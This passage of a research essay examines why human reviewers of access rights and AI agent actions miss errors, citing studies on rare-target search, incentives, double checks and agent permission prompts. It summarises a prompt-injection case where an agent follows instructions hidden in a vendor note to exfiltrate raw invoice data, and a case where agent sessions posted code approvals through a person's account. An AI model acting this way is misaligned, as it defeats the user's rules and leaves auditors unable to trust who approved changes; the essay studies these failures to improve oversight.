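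Detection can be far worse when errors are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if several per cent of the entitlements in an access review are errors, a reviewer might see one especially dangerous kind only once in years.

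The effect may not carry over from images to lists of access rights. Even with medical images, it doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger threshold shift in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right, but access reviewers get no such feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, a shortage of bad items can even have the opposite effect and make them count more borderline cases as bad. Judging whether an entitlement is excessive resembles that kind of sorting at least as much as it resembles looking for a weapon.

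Reviewers do hear complaints, but nearly all are about access they removed, so they could easily conclude that rejections are usually mistakes.

There is also some dispute over how separate this effect is from mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering could account for most of the extra misses in the low-prevalence group. If that holds up in other tasks, rarity causes misses partly through boredom, and more varied reviews could reduce both.

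Remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and it also raised false alarms. Kunar and colleagues got a similar result with untrained volunteers who looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, with no change in d′. In another experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not for cancers.

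An organisation that suspects this effect should try to change what reviewers expect to find, for example by mixing in test items and giving reviewers feedback on them. It should also count wrong rejections, since these may rise too.

### When skimming pays

Economists would start with what the reviewer gets out of reading. For one item, careful reading is worthwhile if

base rate × added chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the time

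Suppose that skimming a list catches 20% of the excess entitlements on it and careful reading catches 80%. Careful reading takes two more minutes per item, and the reviewer's time is worth $1 a minute. One in a thousand of the excess entitlements left in place leads to a $500,000 fraud and the rest do no harm, so each costs the company $500 on average. The reviewer's own expected loss from each is only $10, because hardly anyone traces a fraud back to an old approval.

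| Base rate | Company's gain from reading one item | Reviewer's gain | Cost of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.50 | $0.03 | $2 |
| 2% | $6.00 | $0.12 | $2 |
| 22.8% | $68.40 | $1.37 | $2 |

At a base rate of 0.5%, the company is better off if she skims. At 2%, her reading would gain the company three times what it costs, but she would give up $2 worth of her other work to avoid an expected loss of 12 cents. Even at the 22.8% that the specialists estimated, she is better off skimming. At a 2% base rate, she would have to bear about $167 of the $500 loss before reading was worthwhile for her. These amounts are invented, but the conflict arises whenever the reviewer bears a small enough part of the loss.

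The argument has a history in computer security. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that people act rationally when they ignore advice about passwords and fake websites, because the effort of following it outweighs the losses from the attacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a developer who skims an AI agent's changes, and describes experiments in which people checked AI output more when checking was easier or the consequences of an error were more obvious. So people respond to these incentives, but that doesn't prove that any particular reviewer has weighed them.

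Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should check an AI model's draft. In his main example, an error in the draft takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with later if nobody notices it. The first minute of checking saves 590 minutes with a probability of roughly one fifth of the error rate, so checking saves time on average only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If the person checking would have to spend only a tenth of the 600 minutes themselves, the error rate at which checking saves them time rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

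A checker who bears the full cost and knows the error rate should check for about 12 minutes when the error rate is 10%, and about four when it is 2%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an undetected error, because the checker spends less time checking when errors are rarer. Cleaning up access rights before a review might likewise save reviewers time without reducing the number of excess entitlements left afterwards. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it weakens under other assumptions.

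Reviewers also have to guess the base rate of errors, and they check less when their guess is low. A manager who carefully examines 84 entitlements and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below 3.5%. A manager who skims 84 entitlements and notices nothing has learned much less, but may well feel just as sure that the list has no errors.

Volume affects this calculation because checking one item delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait. As the queue grows, it makes sense for the reviewer to check only the drafts that look riskiest, so scrutiny per item falls even though nobody in the model gets tired. Rest breaks would reduce scrutiny further by lengthening the queue. An organisation would do better to make each check quicker, or to make missed errors matter more to the person checking.

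### Whether volume explains the access review results

In the European campaign described earlier, the average reviewer had about 84 items to decide. At eight seconds per decision, the pace in Baumer and colleagues' experiment, that would take about 11 minutes. Mackworth's observers lasted nearly three times as long before their performance dropped, and the mammography experts kept going for hours. Fatigue from a long session is therefore a poor explanation for what the average reviewer did.

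The average may hide large differences between reviewers, though. The study doesn't report how the items were spread across them, and system administrators often answer for many more people than a team manager does. If a tenth of the reviewers had half of the items, each of them would have faced about 420 decisions, which would take 56 minutes at the same pace, while the rest would have needed about six minutes each. Attention could then have declined among the few people who made half of the decisions. A simple way to look for this would be to compare removal rates between long and short lists, and between the start and end of each list.

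The 11 minutes are also based on a fast pace. If checking an item properly takes two more minutes, as in the example above, 84 items take three hours. Anyone could stay attentive for that long once a quarter, but it is a lot of unrewarded work for a busy manager. So volume could have reduced scrutiny even on lists of average length.

How much rarity could explain depends on how common excessive entitlements were. If 2% of the entitlements were excessive, the reviewers missed at least 35% of them, close to the 30% to 40% that people miss in laboratory searches for rare targets. The low-prevalence effect alone might then explain the result. If 22.8% were excessive, errors were not rare, and the reviewers missed at least 94% of them, far more than the effect has produced when targets were that common. People in the laboratory also knew what a T or a forbidden permission looked like, while a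 manager who reads "release supplier payments" beside a name may not know whether that person still needs that permission.

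## What reviewers cannot see when they decide

Many systems list entitlements under technical names rather than readable descriptions such as "Release supplier payments", so a reviewer has to work out what a right permits before she can ask whether its holder needs it. Rest breaks and shorter lists don't make those names easier to understand.

### What one decision requires

Suppose Okafor moved from payments to invoice entry in the spring and appears on his new manager's access review list in October. His entry reads "J. Okafor, FIN-AP-PRL-02", next to buttons for approving and revoking. The manager needs five pieces of information to judge this entry properly.

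| Question | What the line shows | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the right permit? | FIN-AP-PRL-02 | Releasing payments to suppliers |
| What is his present job? | Nothing | Invoice clerk since April |
| Why did he get the right? | Nothing | His former manager requested it for the payments job |
| Does he use it? | Nothing | Last used in March |
| Who else holds it? | Nothing | Six payments clerks, and nobody else in invoice entry |

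Anyone who saw the right-hand column would remove the entitlement within seconds. For a reviewer who sees only the line, approval is the better guess, because if 20 of 1,000 entitlements are excessive, this one has a 2% chance of being excessive.

Now suppose the manager learns that Okafor hasn't used the right for six months. If 80% of excess entitlements go unused for that long, and so do 10% of needed ones (some serve a yearly task), then 16 excess and 98 needed entitlements fit the description. The chance that Okafor's is excessive rises to 14%, which is still not enough for most managers to remove it. She then learns that nobody else on his team holds the right. If that is true of 60% of the excess entitlements and 5% of the needed ones, about ten excess and five needed entitlements remain, and the chance is two in three. The reason for the original grant settles the matter. (These percentages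 are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent.)

A reviewer without these facts can read every line carefully and still approve nearly everything, because nothing on the list distinguishes the bad items from the good ones. A manager at least knows what her own staff do, but an administrator who reviews a whole application may not. In the European campaign, one such administrator approved access for two people who had left.

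Okafor's line resembles what commercial tools show first. *Access Certification*, by Edwards, an employee of the access management software company Okta, describes Okta's "deliberately uncluttered" review page, which lists the user, their email address, the name of the resource and the buttons. Clicking on a line opens a panel with the person's title, department and manager, and the results of earlier reviews. For some applications the panel also shows when the person last used them, but for a group it shows only the group's name. Since July 2024 customers have been able to add fields to the main page. As Edwards describes them, neither view shows why the right was granted or who else holds it.

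### The people who know and the people who can see

Often someone in the organisation has the missing facts. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 people who managed access to rooms or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. The people who knew what access others should have usually couldn't see what access those others had, while the administrators who could see and change it often didn't know what it should be.

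Written records did little to connect the two groups. One university department recorded each key it issued on a card with the holder's name, but didn't update the cards when it changed a lock. To find out whether someone could enter a room, an administrator had to compare the key number on the card with a separate record for the door. At another organisation, the network administrator considered his own memory the most complete documentation available. A third administrator sent out access lists every month, but two of the recipients checked them only once or twice a year.

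Access review software has since solved part of this problem by showing managers what access exists, but someone still has to supply the reasons for it. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, propose collecting the risks and benefits of access from employees, who know the local details. Okafor could easily tell his manager that he no longer releases payments. But he may prefer to keep the right in case he has to help his old team, so his answer would be useful evidence but shouldn't be the only basis for the decision.

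### AuthzMap and the limits of a better display

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) drew on interviews with security practitioners to study the difficulties reviewers face, then built an interface to reduce them. Jaferian's doctoral thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, reports that the wider field study included 19 practitioners and that he later surveyed another 49 specifically about access reviews.

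The interviews revealed five difficulties. The most obvious is scale, since the number of users, roles and permissions grows quickly. Another is technical complexity, which means reviewers don't understand what they are looking at. Baumer and colleagues call this a lack of knowledge and add that reviewers then make a best guess, which tends to leave unnecessary access in place.

Frequent access reviews are a problem because they interrupt people whose main job is something else. Some don't take part, and the review fails. Baumer and colleagues report that some organisations therefore run reviews every quarter when a yearly one would do, hoping that enough people will respond, which means even more interruptions.

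The remaining two difficulties are human error, which is common when people make many decisions by hand, and exceptional cases. An employee who covers for a colleague on leave or needs temporary access for training holds rights that look excessive to anyone who doesn't know the circumstances. Better information should help most with exceptional cases and technical complexity. It can't shorten the list, but it may help reviewers decide each item faster.

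Jaferian and colleagues then described access review using activity theory, which analyses a task together with the people, tools and rules around it. They concluded that a reviewer must understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They used the theory's guidelines to design an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems on seven review tasks.

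Participants worked faster with AuthzMap in five of the seven tasks. They were more accurate in one task and less accurate in another, with no clear difference in the remaining five. The thesis abstract mentions the gain in accuracy but not the loss.

The two documents also give different numbers of participants, 340 in the paper and 430 in the thesis abstract. A conference poster from the same project, *Helping users review and make sense of access policies in organizations* (2014), also gives 340, so that is the figure to use for the published comparison. The thesis figure may be a typo that swapped two digits, or Jaferian may have added participants later.

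So the better display saved time far more reliably than it improved accuracy, perhaps because a good layout makes facts quicker to find but doesn't ensure that they settle the question. The time saved still matters to an organisation with tens of thousands of items to review. It might also persuade some reviewers to read more carefully, but probably not many. In the earlier example, careful reading took $2 worth of a reviewer's time for an expected benefit of 12 cents. If a better display halved that time, she would still be 88 cents worse off.

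### Adding facts from outside the access system

In *Contributing to Current Challenges in Identity and Access Management with Visual Analytics*, Puchta, Böhm and Pernul (2019) tried to make patterns in access data easier to see by combining interactive graphics with the knowledge of experts inside and outside a company. They used a prototype to show how this could improve understanding. This is a reasonable first step, but a demonstration can't establish that reviewers will catch more errors.

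In *Leveraging Dynamic Information for Identity and Access Management*, Puchta, Groll and Pernul (2021) added outside information to real access reviews at a finance company and an engineering company, each with more than 5,000 employees. Each company held one review with this information and one without it.

| Company | Outside information | Items reviewed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Whether the permission was still needed | 23,260 | 21.62% |
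| Finance | None | 9,006 | 4.67% |
| Engineering | Whether anyone in the role had used it | 3,635 | 7.21% |
| Engineering | None | 17,212 | 2.72% |

The differences are far too large to be chance. But the paired reviews covered different kinds of access, as the researchers acknowledge. At the finance company, the first review covered permissions that didn't belong to any of the company's standard roles, while the second covered mainly the roles themselves. Permissions outside the roles are probably excessive more often than those that experts have just grouped into roles, so managers might have removed more of them even without help.

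The engineering company's comparison has a similar problem. In the review with usage data, people decided which smaller roles to keep in a larger bundle of roles. In the review without usage data, mostly the same people decided which permissions to keep for individual accounts.

Puchta and colleagues treat a higher removal rate as a sign of better reviewing because, they argue, good information gives people the confidence to remove access. That may well be true, but nobody checked whether the extra removals were correct.

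The managers at the finance company also had unusually direct information. In workshops on the standard roles, departments had already stated whether each resource was still needed, and the managers saw the answer as a yes or no. Many of them may have just followed it. That could be a good way to run a review, because the departments knew more than the managers. But the accuracy of the review would then depend on the workshops, and a mistake there could affect thousands of decisions.

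Usage data has limits too, though it looks more objective. Kern notes that access logs are often unavailable, can reveal only some kinds of error, are open to different interpretations and face regulatory restrictions. For example, an administrator may need an emergency right she has never used. Conversely, Okafor might still release a payment now and then because his old team asks him to, and the log would make an inappropriate right look necessary.

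### What an approver of an agent's action needs to know

A person who answers an AI agent's permission prompt needs to know what the command does, why the agent proposed it, what it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched their intentions, whether they could reverse it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

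When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the approval prompt might show the exact command, "git push origin --delete payments-fix". A user who doesn't know Git well could miss that this deletes the branch from the shared server. Even an expert can't tell from the command whether a colleague still has a copy that could be used to restore it.

The agent's software should be able to supply such facts more easily than an access review tool can. It can record what the agent has read and changed, so nobody has to track down a former manager. But a record of actions may leave out the reasons for them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, and thirteen participants reported having to guess why the agent made its choices.

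Sometimes a reviewer needs to know what happened several steps before the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

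### An experiment that varied the prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 80 volunteers to the interfaces, 20 to each, and asked everyone to decide on six harmful and six harmless requests. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants had to judge for themselves whether this broke the user's rules.

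| Prompt | Catch rate | Wrong-rejection rate | Median time per decision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Same facts, linked | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns show the signal detection measures calculated from the pooled results. Participants with more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and readier to reject requests. If people with the shortest prompt had merely lowered their rejection threshold until they caught 75.8% of the harmful requests, they would have wrongly rejected about 29% of the harmless ones. Participants with the linked facts wrongly rejected half as many.

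Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts better may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, participants who saw the linked version approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who saw the log, with a margin of error from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster. As with AuthzMap, the better arrangement affected speed more clearly than accuracy.

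The linked version also did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, which are some of the cases where it should have been most useful. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with either version. One sentence about the combined effect may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The benefit of extra information could be smaller in everyday work. The two simpler prompts left out the user's instruction, which people supervising their own agents would at least partly remember. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also reported a much higher workload with the two fuller versions, and a busy developer might stop reading a prompt that takes half a minute. Participants could also rely on the statement of the combined effect, because the experiment assumed it was correct. Hossain and colleagues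 describe their analysis as exploratory.

### When an explanation raises confidence alone

Other explanations have made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that browses the web and works with files. In the first study, people used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes believed the agent had put three items in the basket, as its log showed, but there were only two.

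The second study compared three shorter presentations of a finished task. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, fewer with a version built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process.

In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface that spelled out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy improved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. With the new interface, participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it again. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, and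 the size of the rise in confidence is uncertain too.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises similar findings from other studies. In those studies, people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

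*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites work in which counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed an AI system's output, improved people's decisions. It also cites a warning that biases and superficial features can lead people to misread explanations.

The calculation about Okafor's payment right suggests why some explanations help and others don't. Six months without use is good evidence that a right is excess, because excess rights go unused that long much more often than needed ones. A tidy account of an agent's steps is weak evidence if the agent can write an equally tidy one when it is wrong. A standard reason such as "required for role" is also weak evidence if people enter it for every right they request. By contrast, the file's origin in the invoice example directly separates a permitted message from a forbidden one.

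Reviewers also have to recognise when the decisive fact is missing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent whose code contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they believed they had checked enough.

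## Who answers for a wrong approval

Even a reviewer with all the available facts must decide how sure she needs to be before she rejects an item. Her answer depends partly on the consequences she would face for each kind of mistake, which are very unequal in an access review.

### What follows each mistake

If Okafor's manager wrongly removes his access to the invoice system, he can't do his job, so he complains. The help desk finds her name beside the decision, and she has to apologise and get the access restored. If she wrongly lets him keep his old right to release payments, nobody complains, and the mistake will most likely never have any consequences. Yet the wrong approval can easily be the worse mistake for the organisation. Baumer and colleagues note that a wrong removal may interrupt work briefly, while a wrong approval leaves a security risk in place.

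If someone misuses Okafor's access right years later, the manager will share the blame with everyone who approved it before her. Okafor's former manager requested it, the application's owner granted it, and earlier reviewers kept it. The current manager can fairly say that she saw no reason to overrule them. But their approvals are a good reason for hers only if they examined the access right themselves, and the records don't show whether they did.

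### How sure a reviewer needs to be

Let C_r be the reviewer's personal cost of a wrong rejection, C_a her personal cost of a wrong approval, and p the probability that the item is bad, given everything she knows. If she rejects the item, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_r, because she pays only if it was good. If she approves it, her expected cost is p × C_a. Rejecting is cheaper for her when

(1 − p) × C_r < p × C_a

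which rearranges to

p > C_r ÷ (C_r + C_a)

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad for the reviewer, she should reject anything that is more likely bad than good. If a wrong rejection is nine times as bad for her as a wrong approval, she should reject something only when she is more than 90% sure it is bad.

The earlier example of skimming put the expected loss from an excess entitlement at $500 for the company and $10 for the reviewer. Suppose also that a wrong rejection costs the reviewer $30 in time and embarrassment. It costs the company $100, which includes her $30, the colleague's lost work and the help desk's time. (All these amounts are invented.)

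The table applies both sets of costs to a list of 1,000 entitlements, 20 of them excessive. The reviewer can tell good items from bad as well as the careful reviewer described earlier, with a d′ of 3.5. Her best rejection threshold in signal detection terms is

c = ln[((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (C_r ÷ C_a)] ÷ d′

| | Reviewer follows her own costs | Reviewer follows the company's costs |
|---|---|---|
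| Cost of a wrong rejection | $30 | $100 |
| Cost of a wrong approval | $10 | $500 |
| Rejects if the item is bad with a probability above | 75% | 16.7% |
| c | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Bad items rejected, of 20 (average) | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Good items rejected, of 980 (average) | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Cost of all mistakes to the reviewer | $97 | $267 |
| Cost of all mistakes to the company | $3,800 | $2,160 |

When she decides based on her own costs, she saves herself about $170 and costs the company about $1,640. She reads every line equally well in both columns, so she isn't rubber-stamping.

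The two thresholds can lead to different decisions about Okafor's payment right. In the earlier calculation, the chance that it was excessive rose from 14% to two in three as his manager learned more. At 14%, keeping it is the better choice under both thresholds. At two in three, the company would want it removed, but approving it would still be better for his manager.

Unequal penalties for errors do more damage when the reviewer has little information. With a d′ of 1.5 instead of 3.5, a reviewer who weighs errors as the company does catches 22% of the excess entitlements, while one who weighs them by their consequences for her catches about 0.5%. She reads the whole list and approves almost all of it, because she is almost never 75% sure that an entitlement is excess.

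The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling the penalty for both kinds of mistake leaves it at 75%. To lower it to 16.7%, the company could raise her cost of a wrong approval from $10 to $150 or cut her cost of a wrong rejection from $30 to $2. The second option is probably easier to arrange, for example by letting people restore their own access for a week while someone looks into it.

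The rule also predicts that reviewers will readily remove the access of people who have left, because nobody complains about those removals and auditors can easily find the ones a reviewer missed. The reviewers at the IRS and Entrust who quickly found former users' access fit this prediction. But access left with former users is also the easiest error to recognise, so these cases can't show that the risk of complaints or audit findings made the difference.

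A developer who answers an AI agent's permission prompts is in a somewhat better position. Wrongly rejecting a command loses her a minute or two and brings no complaints from colleagues, while wrongly approving one may well damage her own files. Her losses therefore resemble the company's more closely, except when most of the damage would fall on other people, as when the agent deletes branches on a shared server.

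Real reviewers aren't purely selfish. Many managers care about their employer's security, and some would remove a doubtful access right even if people complained. Others may keep it because it is already there. This tendency, called status quo bias, matters for the experiment on preselected answers.

### What audits reward

Auditors could discourage wrong approvals by finding them, but it is far easier to check that a review is complete. Anyone can see whether each line has an answer, a name and a date. To see whether the answer is right, an auditor has to find out what Okafor's job requires.

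Suppose two managers each have 84 lines to review. One examines 60 properly, runs out of time and leaves 24 blank. The other approves all 84 in five minutes. If the auditor tests only for completion, the first manager fails and the second passes. Removals also create extra paperwork, because someone must show that the access ended. Approving everything is therefore the quickest way to a clean audit file, and organisations that worry about low participation are under pressure to favour it.

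The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, warns that checking for a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. It wants auditors to examine how the reviewer investigated anything unexpected, what she concluded, what information she used, and whether she had the competence and authority for the job, rather than rely on management's word alone. The US regulator of auditors had already reported in 2013 that audit firms often tested management reviews poorly, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

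This advice suits financial reviews better than access reviews. A manager who looks into an unexpected jump in travel costs leaves behind emails and an explanation. In an access review, though, a manager who considers 80 access rights and correctly keeps them all leaves the same 80 ticks as one who never looked. An auditor would learn more there from the random recheck of approvals suggested earlier.

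### Whether a second approver helps

Organisations that worry about wrong approvals often ask for a second signature. If two people with the same catch rate check independently, a bad item gets through only when both miss it:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − catch rate)²

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of checkers who each catch 70% of errors. Two of them should catch 91%, and three should catch 97.3%. Wrong rejections also increase with more reviewers. If one objection removes access, two reviewers who each wrongly reject 0.4% of the good items will together reject about 0.8%.

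The calculation fails if both people tend to miss the same items. Two reviewers who see only "FIN-AP-PRL-02" are missing the same information, and adding a third wouldn't help. Suppose nobody could recognise half of the errors each checker misses, because the list lacks the necessary information. Two checkers would then catch 82% of errors instead of 91%.

People may also try less hard when they know that someone else will check (social loafing). If each person's catch rate falls from 70% to 45%, the pair does no better than one person working alone. Shared blame adds to the problem, because a reviewer who expects to bear only half of the $10 loss from a wrong approval should reject only when she is at least 86% sure that approval would be wrong, up from 75%.

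In laboratory experiments, loafing depends on what people know about their partner's work. In experiments Cymek describes, people monitoring an automated chemical plant checked its decisions less often when they worked in pairs than when they worked alone. In one of these experiments, the two people together checked no more than one person did alone. In another study, people who proofread a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

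In each of Cymek's own two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in teams of two, searching images for rare targets. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, there was no sign of loafing, and teams found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent less time searching but found as many targets as the first inspectors, and the teams still did better than the individuals.

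Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before giving it to a patient. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues against making this compulsory. She and her colleagues observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital whose policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of them. Only 1% of the checks were independent, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they went along. Double-checked doses had no fewer errors. Westbrook also cites a US study of a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors and deaths did not increase over the 40-month study, which covered 4,417 children.

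*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of other children's wards, describes such checks as "performative at best". The nurses provided the two signatures that the rule required. One explained why she didn't repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A manager who sees the same access right every quarter could reason the same way, and would usually be correct.

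Independent checking does better, though less well than the formula predicts. In a randomised trial by Westbrook's team, 82 nurses checked drugs containing planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Fully independent pairs would have caught about 89%, so pairing achieved roughly half of the expected gain. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs, which seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs caught more together. Only experienced nurses benefited, catching 63% alone and 83% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

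Other evidence from hospitals is limited. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double-checking and 2.98 without, a difference the researchers doubted was clinically relevant. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

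A second approver is therefore most likely to help if she has different information and decides before seeing the first answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* similarly recommends that the second nurse checking a drug work from the original order before looking at her colleague's check. In an access review, a manager and a system administrator might make a good pair. The manager at the European company could have corrected the administrator who approved access for two people who had left, but a second administrator would probably have approved it too.

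### When the record cannot show who decided

A second approval is useful only if the organisation knows who or what made it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company that couldn't tell. Manji is the technical lead of that company, Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software and had three engineers, including him. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. Like many software companies, it required someone other than a change's author to approve the change before it could join the main version of the code. SOC 2 doesn't require approval by a second person, but the company chose to offer these approvals as evidence that it controlled changes.

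Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they acted through his account on GitHub, the site where the company kept its code. From 28 September to 16 October 2026, his account approved 86 of his colleagues' changes, and agent sessions submitted all of those approvals. From 3 October, 263 changes were merged into the main version, excluding routine updates by a bot. All of them had the required approval, but for 71 (27%), the only approvals came from agents using his account.

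In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also had markers of an agent's work. GitHub shows these as one person checking another's code, even though agents made the change and submitted the approval.

Manji made some of the decisions himself and had an agent session pass them on. He left others to sessions he had told to look hard for faults. He kept no record of which were which, and the GitHub records and saved agent sessions aren't enough to tell them apart.

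The approvals for the other 192 merges came from the two engineers' accounts, but one engineer also used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. This engineer approved two later changes on condition that someone fix a particular problem, and GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals. A recorded approval can therefore mean that a person read the code, checked an agent's reading of it or approved it conditionally, or that an agent made the decision.

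By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product, where Manji expects an auditor to look. He thinks an auditor would assume Manji gave the approvals himself, and he plans to disclose how they came about. He recommends that teams give agents separate accounts, record each decision through a channel agents cannot use, and state what a person's approval is supposed to mean. He had not yet tested these measures.

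The count of approvals is reliable, because Manji matched the agents' commands with GitHub's records and confirmed all 15 approvals he checked by hand. How often this happens elsewhere is unknown. The study covers one small firm, and the rule applied without exceptions for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers he surveyed and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No auditor had assessed the evidence.

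### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, specifically those classed as "high-risk". That class depends on what a system is for, so an agent isn't included just because it acts on its own. In the text current as of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

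For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Article says nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checking matters, given what happened when nurses checked together. The rule can be waived for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats requiring two people as disproportionate.

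None of this applies yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligations because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

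Article 14 directly addresses missing information and missing authority as causes of wrong approvals. For automation bias, it relies on overseers being aware of the bias, which may not reduce it much. It sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and it doesn't settle who is liable when an overseer approves something harmful.

### Blame without control

Critics argue that a required human overseer can be blamed for a system she had little power to control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her analysis of an aircraft accident. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilot was left to blame. An access reviewer can be blamed in the same way. If the list was complete and the reviewer answered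 every line, the investigators of a fraud will find nothing wrong except her decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing AI agent and approves the wrongful freezing of customers' accounts. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds per proposal. The book argues that a company relying on such a reviewer has "designed for blame rather than for control", and should correct the agent's faulty reasoning instead of expecting someone to catch the bad proposals that result.

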